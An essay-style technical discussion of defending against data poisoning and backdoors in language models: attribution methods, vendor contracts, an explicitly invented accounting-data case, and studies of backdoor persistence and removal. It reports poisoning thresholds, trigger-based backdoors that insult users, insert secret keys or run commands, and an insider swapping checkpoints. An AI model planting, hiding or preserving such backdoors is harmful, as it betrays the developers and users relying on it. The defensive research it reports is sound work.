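Suppose a model is already in use and starts recommending cinnamon with everything. Data attribution tries to work out which training examples were responsible. The obvious test is to remove an example, train again and see what changes, but nobody can do that for billions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a training example $z$ and an output $q$, the estimate is

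$$I(z,q)=\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

$L$ is the loss, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability. Each gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction of parameter change that changes that loss fastest. If the gradients for $z$ and $q$ point in similar directions, the estimate is large, which means that removing $z$ should make $q$ less likely. $H$ corrects for the model being far more sensitive to some parameter changes than to others.

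$H$ also makes the method computationally intensive. For a model with 1 billion parameters, it is a table with $10^{18}$ entries. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC, which replaces the full table with much smaller pieces for each layer. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC in 2023 to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters, though they did not search the whole training set. Chang and colleagues later searched a complete pre-training set of about 160 billion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters. The largest part of the K2-Horizon corpus is more than 130 times the size of that training set.

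Accuracy is a more serious problem than size. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested influence functions on pre-training data and found that the top-ranked examples were relevant on average but didn't always have the property being investigated. For example, if researchers want to know why a model put cinnamon in an omelette recipe, the method may return omelette recipes without cinnamon. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting the examples.

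In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) instead train the finished model slightly towards the suspicious output, then slightly away from it, and check which training examples become easier or harder for the model to predict. They report better results than earlier methods but still describe attribution as a fundamental open problem. Banerjee and Aarne likewise list the targeted retrieval of poisoned data among the most important unsolved problems in auditing.

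Attribution is mostly unnecessary for a trigger phrase. Once the laboratory knows that "copper Tuesday" is the trigger, an ordinary text search will find all 200 pairs. Attribution would be most valuable for poison that leaves no visible trace in the text, such as the poison in Phantom Transfer. But Weckbecker and colleagues got mixed results when they tried attribution on hidden preferences for animals.

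Identifying a bad lot should be easier than identifying every bad document, because the errors partly cancel out. If a lot supplied 1% of the training examples, about ten of the 1,000 most influential examples should come from it by chance. If 150 do, the lot deserves a closer look. The laboratory can then retrain a small model without that lot and see whether the cinnamon disappears.

If attribution does not identify a suspect lot, the laboratory can use binary search. It trains a model on half of its lots, checks whether the behaviour appears, and keeps halving the group that must contain the poison. For 64 lots this takes six rounds, provided the trial model is large enough to learn the behaviour and all the poison is in one lot. An attacker who put 50 documents in each of five lots could defeat this search, because each half might contain too little poison to reproduce the behaviour.

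## Contracts, acceptance decisions and what to do when a dataset proves bad

Tracing a planted behaviour back to one lot among 64 takes several rounds of training. Keeping bad data out is much easier, but a laboratory doesn't have the resources to run every check on every lot, so it has to decide which lots need the most evidence.

### Ranking the lots

The most important consideration is how strongly a given lot of data can shape the model. About ten poisoned examples may be too many in fine-tuning data, while pre-training can probably tolerate somewhat more. A hidden behaviour also does more damage in an agent that runs commands than in a chatbot. The second consideration is how many strangers could have written or edited the text, including reviewers and the staff of any firm that recruited the writers.

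| Rank | Typical lot | Minimum evidence before training |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Fine-tuning examples from hundreds of freelancers | Hashes from the day each writer submitted their work, 50 examples traced to real people, filters with a measured catch rate, and a trial on the whole lot with controls |
| Middle | Web pages for pre-training, or synthetic text from another developer's model | Tested filters, plus limits on open sources for web pages, or the model version and prompts for synthetic text |
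| Basic | A magazine's archive for pre-training, if only its own staff could edit it | A signed manifest, the contracts behind it, and ordinary filters |

A data lot that would be hard to replace should move up a rank, because the laboratory will be tempted to excuse gaps in the evidence when it has no alternative, and removing the data later will do more damage. If ten vendors could supply similar data, a missing record is reason enough to reject the lot.

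The rank should reflect the most sensitive use the laboratory permits. If someone later wants to use a magazine archive for fine-tuning, the archive needs the stricter checks first.

### Quarantine, partial use and second suppliers

Quarantine suits a batch of data when someone can resolve the doubt about it, such as whether a break-in at the vendor reached its files. The laboratory keeps the batch on an isolated system and sets a deadline for deciding whether to accept it. Without a deadline, the batch may stay there until a team in a hurry uses it.

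Using part of a dataset makes sense when the doubt concerns an identifiable group, such as one recruiter's writers. The laboratory should leave out everything that group supplied, because an attacker may have planted examples that nobody has noticed.

Reducing a doubtful lot's weight in training can strengthen the effect of any poisoned data in it. In one of the number-list experiments by Clarke and colleagues, cutting the poisoned share of 30,000 lists from 100% to 30% raised the rate of German answers to the trigger name from zero to 58.7%.

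A laboratory normally mixes a supplier's lot with plenty of clean data, and reducing the number of poisoned examples in that mix does weaken the attack. In one experiment, training on archaic bird names caused a model to answer like someone from the nineteenth century when the trigger name appeared. It did so 77.3% of the time with 600 poisoned examples, and 7.7% of the time with 100 in a training set of the same size. The laboratory should therefore reduce the number of suspect examples in the training set, not just add more clean ones.

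This affects how the buyer should use a second supplier. If it buys 40,000 honest cooking pairs and mixes them with the suspect ones, the honest pairs provide the contrast that helps a model learn the trigger. They are more useful as a replacement for the suspect pairs, or as the control group in a trial. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned fairly small models, so the effect may be weaker in larger models or other kinds of training.

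### Contract terms that make checking possible

Most of these checks need the vendor's cooperation, which is much easier to get before the laboratory signs a contract. Lowenstein Sandler tells vendors that funds want firm warranties about where data came from, not just an indemnity for intellectual property claims. Such an indemnity would help a laboratory if a publisher sued, but not if it had to retrain a model because the data proved bad.

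The law firm suggests a warranty that the vendor isn't aware of any material problem. This is too weak against poisoning, as is a certificate of no known compromise. A better warranty lists the checks the vendor carried out on every writer, so the laboratory can prove a breach by finding a writer the vendor never checked.

Audit rights are harder to negotiate. Lowenstein Sandler notes that funds resist giving vendors broad access to their premises or computer systems, partly because doing so may break the funds' own security rules. It suggests that funds instead promise reasonable cooperation after a suspected breach. A training-data vendor can raise the same objection, since an auditor from one laboratory might see a rival's projects. But if someone has quietly altered the data, waiting for a suspected breach would be too late. A reasonable compromise is to give the laboratory the right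 to inspect the logs and originals for 50 examples it chooses from its own lots.

| Term | What the laboratory can enforce | What a small vendor can't pay for, and a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty on origin | A refund if the vendor misdescribed the writers or skipped a promised check | Compensation for every dishonest writer; a promise to carry out named checks |
| Disclosure of subcontractors | Refusal of data from firms it hasn't approved | A legal team to investigate each recruiter; a list of recruiters with each delivery |
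| Audit of the production process | Access to originals, edit logs and the people who made changes | A yearly outside audit; a remote check at the laboratory's expense |
| Prompt breach notice | A claim for damages if the vendor knew and stayed silent | Round-the-clock monitoring; notice within two days of learning of a problem |
| Retained originals | Comparison of the delivered text with what writers submitted | Very little, since 50,000 examples of 1,000 tokens take up about 200 megabytes |
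| Remedies | Refunds, replacement data and help with tracing | The cost of retraining; part of the price held back for a year |

A requirement to report breaches only helps if the vendor can detect them. Lowenstein Sandler accepts that at a small company, the founder may be the one who handles a compliance problem, with help from an outside lawyer. A laboratory should get that person's direct number and ask who covers when they are away. It also needs the right to suspend work immediately, as Meta did with Mercor, without incurring a penalty.

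Large promises of compensation are often worth little. A company with $2 million in the bank can't pay for a $50 million training run. It is much easier for the laboratory to withhold money it hasn't yet paid than to collect compensation. Lowenstein Sandler recommends a free trial so that a fund can test data in its current operations. The same warranties should apply during a laboratory's free trial, because a model trained on a sample may end up in use.

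### An invented purchase of 50,000 examples

This example and its prices are invented. A laboratory wants 50,000 question-and-answer pairs about small-business accounting, written by accountants, to fine-tune an assistant. A vendor with 12 employees offers them at $60 each, $3 million in total. The lot falls into the strict rank.

According to the questionnaire, 180 of the writers work directly for the vendor and another 40 came through a recruiter. The vendor refuses to pay for retraining but agrees that the laboratory will pay only for the examples it accepts and will hold back 10% of the payment for a year.

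| Step | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire and calls | The vendor discloses the recruiter | $6,000 |
| Contract review | All the writers signed over their rights | $24,000 |
| Tracing 50 examples | The vendor identifies 47 writers; the recruiter is slow to identify the other three | $12,000 |
| Hash checks, filters and benchmark search | All hashes match; one unusual phrase recurs | $4,500 |
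| Accountants read 1,000 examples | A few mistakes, nothing suspicious | $15,000 |
| Eight trial runs on a 70-billion-parameter model | The phrase changes the model's answers | $18,500 |
| Follow-up and four more runs | The effect disappears without the recruiter's examples | $7,750 |

The phrase "under the Dunmore schedule" appears in 31 examples by three of the recruiter's writers, and most of these examples advise a business to deduct the whole cost of equipment in one year. The accountants who read the sample had only about a 13% chance of seeing the phrase twice. When testers add it to 200 new questions, the share of answers giving that advice rises from 12% to 31% in models trained on the lot, and from 12% to 13% in the controls.

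This looks like a backdoor, but there is an innocent explanation. One of the writers says all three used to work at a firm with a template of that name, and sends a copy. The template recommends deducting small equipment in one year, so a model that learned it correctly would behave in much the same way. However, nine of the 31 examples are about vehicles, for which the template spreads the deduction over five years. The other two writers don't reply.

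The laboratory can't tell whether this is sabotage or carelessness, but it doesn't have to. The three writers supplied 900 examples, which would cost about $54,000 to replace. If repeating the fine-tuning would cost $2 million, leaving the examples out is worthwhile whenever the chance of poisoning is above

$$\frac{54{,}000}{2{,}000{,}000}=2.7\%$$

The real threshold is lower because this calculation leaves out any harm to customers. Nobody at the laboratory would put the chance below 2.7%, so the laboratory rejects the 900 examples.

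The recruiter's other 8,100 examples are worth $486,000, which gives a threshold of about 24%. The laboratory's suspicion of the people who wrote them is below that, but the recruiter still hasn't explained how it checks identities, so the laboratory quarantines these examples for 60 days. It accepts the remaining 41,000 examples for $2.46 million and holds back $246,000 of the payment.

The checks cost $87,750, or about 3% of the purchase price. Computing time makes up only about $5,250 of this, at $3 per chip-hour, while the lawyers cost more than four times as much. Skipping the trial to reduce computing costs would save too little to be worthwhile.

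### When a lot proves bad after training

Eight months later, another of the vendor's customers discovers that one of the accepted writers has been planting examples. The writer supplied 400 of the 41,000 examples, including 60 about bakeries whose answers all leave out payroll tax. The filters missed these 60 because "bakery" is an ordinary word and the questions share no unusual phrase.

The laboratory first blocks the lot's hashes so that no new training run can use it. It then searches its run records and finds two models that trained on the lot. One of them also wrote synthetic accounting answers for a third model. The third model did not train on the lot, but it could still have picked up the behaviour, so the laboratory has to trace each model's output as well as its training data.

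While it investigates, the laboratory should limit what the affected models can do. Hu and colleagues recommend running an agent in an isolated environment with as few permissions as possible, and asking a person to confirm risky actions. They consider this more practical than trying to guarantee clean data, because a backdoored agent still has to issue a command that is visible to a monitor. Such monitoring works better against malicious commands than against bad advice, since a bad answer about a bakery's taxes, for example, triggers no alarm.

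Testers then ask each model matched questions about bakeries and other shops, and compare the answers with those of a model trained without the lot. They should test finished models. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the command-running backdoor rarely worked right after pre-training, because the model hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation. The backdoor emerged after the first stage of post-training. A laboratory that tested only the earlier version might have declared it safe and built another backdoored agent from it.

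### Whether further training removes planted behaviour

Continuing to train on clean data would be the cheapest repair, but it does not reliably remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues continued pre-training Pythia on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and a backdoor that made the model switch to German weakened slowly. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training, but they tried only three mixtures, too few to explain the differences. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, but later reinforcement learning did not consistently remove the rest.

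*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) compared five repairs on two 4-billion-parameter models. Each model had six versions, each with a different backdoor that made it insult the user, refuse a harmless request or insert a secret key into code. The table gives the average attack success rate after repair.

| Repair | Needs the trigger? | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
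| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| BD-VAX, which suppresses suspicious parts of the model | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| CROW, which keeps the model's layers consistent | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuning on normal answers to triggered prompts | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| NEEDLE, a direct edit of the weights | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

Results differed greatly between backdoors, which the averages don't show. Fine-tuning on triggered prompts almost completely removed the insults and refusals, but the code backdoors still worked at least 84% of the time. The training examples were general instructions, so the model may not have learned to ignore the trigger when writing code. CROW worked well on Gemma, but it also reduced the model's measured ability by about 15% and made it give harmful answers more often.

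NEEDLE compares the model's internal activity on triggered and ordinary prompts and finds the direction $b$ in which they differ most clearly. It then changes the weights $W$ that each of the later layers uses to write its output:

$$W' = W-\frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u\rVert^{2}}$$

Here $u$ is the part of $b$ that doesn't overlap with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. The edit makes $b^{\top}W'$ zero, so the layer can no longer contribute anything in the backdoor's direction. Subtracting along $u$ instead of $b$ leaves the refusal directions alone, which matters because $b$ overlaps with them. In one test, an edit that ignored the refusal directions raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 points, compared with about 6 for the full method.

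These results are good, but they depend on knowing the trigger. They also come from backdoors planted by fine-tuning, so they provide little evidence about removing backdoors learned in pre-training. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (May 2026) described the effective removal of backdoors learned in fine-tuning as an unsolved problem, which still seems right when the trigger is unknown.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, offer some hope of removing backdoors whose triggers are unknown. They studied eight backdoors in six models. To remove one, they added its trigger to 1% of a set of ordinary documents, left the text after it unchanged, and trained the model on the set for 20 steps. The model learned to ignore that trigger and sometimes several others. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched to German also removed the one that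 switched to French. Both backdoors remained after training on the same kind of documents without triggers, though 20 steps is a short test.

One suggestion is that a developer could plant its own backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of removing an attacker's too. I would be cautious about this. All eight triggers tested consisted of three unusual words, so the model may have learned only to ignore that pattern. Removing other backdoors also had little effect on the two that made the model produce a fixed sentence. The command-running backdoor produces a fixed command, so it may be equally hard to remove.

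Unlearning methods try to make a trained model behave as though it had never seen certain data. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight such methods on image classifiers and language models. Each method was given every poisoned example, though a real laboratory is unlikely to have them all. No method removed the effects of all the attacks. The paper concludes that these methods offer limited benefit over retraining.

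The trigger may still affect a model after a repair appears to work. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) warns that a lower attack success rate can hide an effect that remains or has shifted to a different output. Testers should therefore compare all of a repaired model's answers with and without the trigger. The repair has failed if the accounting assistant now includes payroll tax for bakeries but has started to omit sales tax.

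### Retraining, rolling back and telling customers

The bad accounting examples entered during fine-tuning, so the laboratory can go back to a copy of the model saved before that stage and repeat the fine-tuning without them. It should check the saved copy's signature first. The Coalition for Secure AI describes how a malicious insider could alter a recent copy and then force a restart, so the training program loads the altered version. An attacker could also cause a false alarm about a dataset to get the laboratory to load an altered copy.

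Rolling back works less well for pre-training, because the bad documents may be spread through the whole run. The laboratory may then have to choose between retraining at enormous cost and relying on a repair it can't fully trust. If the model is a chatbot and the trigger is known, a tested repair with continued monitoring may be acceptable until the next model is ready. I wouldn't accept that for an agent with access to customers' servers.

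Retraining is safe only if the new data is clean. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which attackers had manipulated 1% of the training data, and retraining failed to remove the damage even after researchers deleted 80% of the manipulated items. This fits the evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters. If an attacker planted 1,000 examples and the laboratory found 800, the remaining 200 would be twenty times the fine-tuning limit. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that existing unlearning methods get much worse when less than 80% of the bad data is known.

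The laboratory should therefore leave out all 400 of the writer's examples, not just the 60 about bakeries. If it can't rule out that the writer had other accounts, it should drop the entire lot. That would mean losing $2.46 million of data, but repeating the fine-tuning twice would cost more than repeating it once with less data.

The laboratory should notify customers before it has finished investigating. The first notice should list the affected versions and dates, describe the behaviour, and explain what to do in the meantime. If an agent might run a malicious command, the notice should go out the same day. Publishing the exact trigger before a repair is ready would let anyone use it. Blocking inputs that contain the trigger may help if it is a rare string, but Hu and colleagues note that blocking an ordinary-looking file path would also interfere with legitimate work.

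Replacing a model doesn't correct the answers it has already given. Bakeries that used the accounting assistant may already have filed the wrong figures, so the notice should specify which past work customers should check. Customers who downloaded the model also need a replacement file, because the laboratory can't update their copies.

### What developers disclose about their suppliers

Customers can find out very little about how a laboratory vets its data. Developers publish system cards for many new models, describing how they tested each model and what risks they found. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. A customer can't tell from this description who supplied the private datasets or how Anthropic checked them.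 The card for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on training data and on Anthropic's crowd workers.

The public summaries required in the EU, including OpenAI's, don't explain how developers chose their vendors, because the official template doesn't cover this.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of vendors would show a thief where to look. But a laboratory could safely publish the number of suppliers it audited in the past year, the share of lots it rejected, and whether it keeps the original deliveries. It could also say how soon it would tell customers about poisoned data. A large customer can already ask for prompt notice in its own contract with the laboratory.
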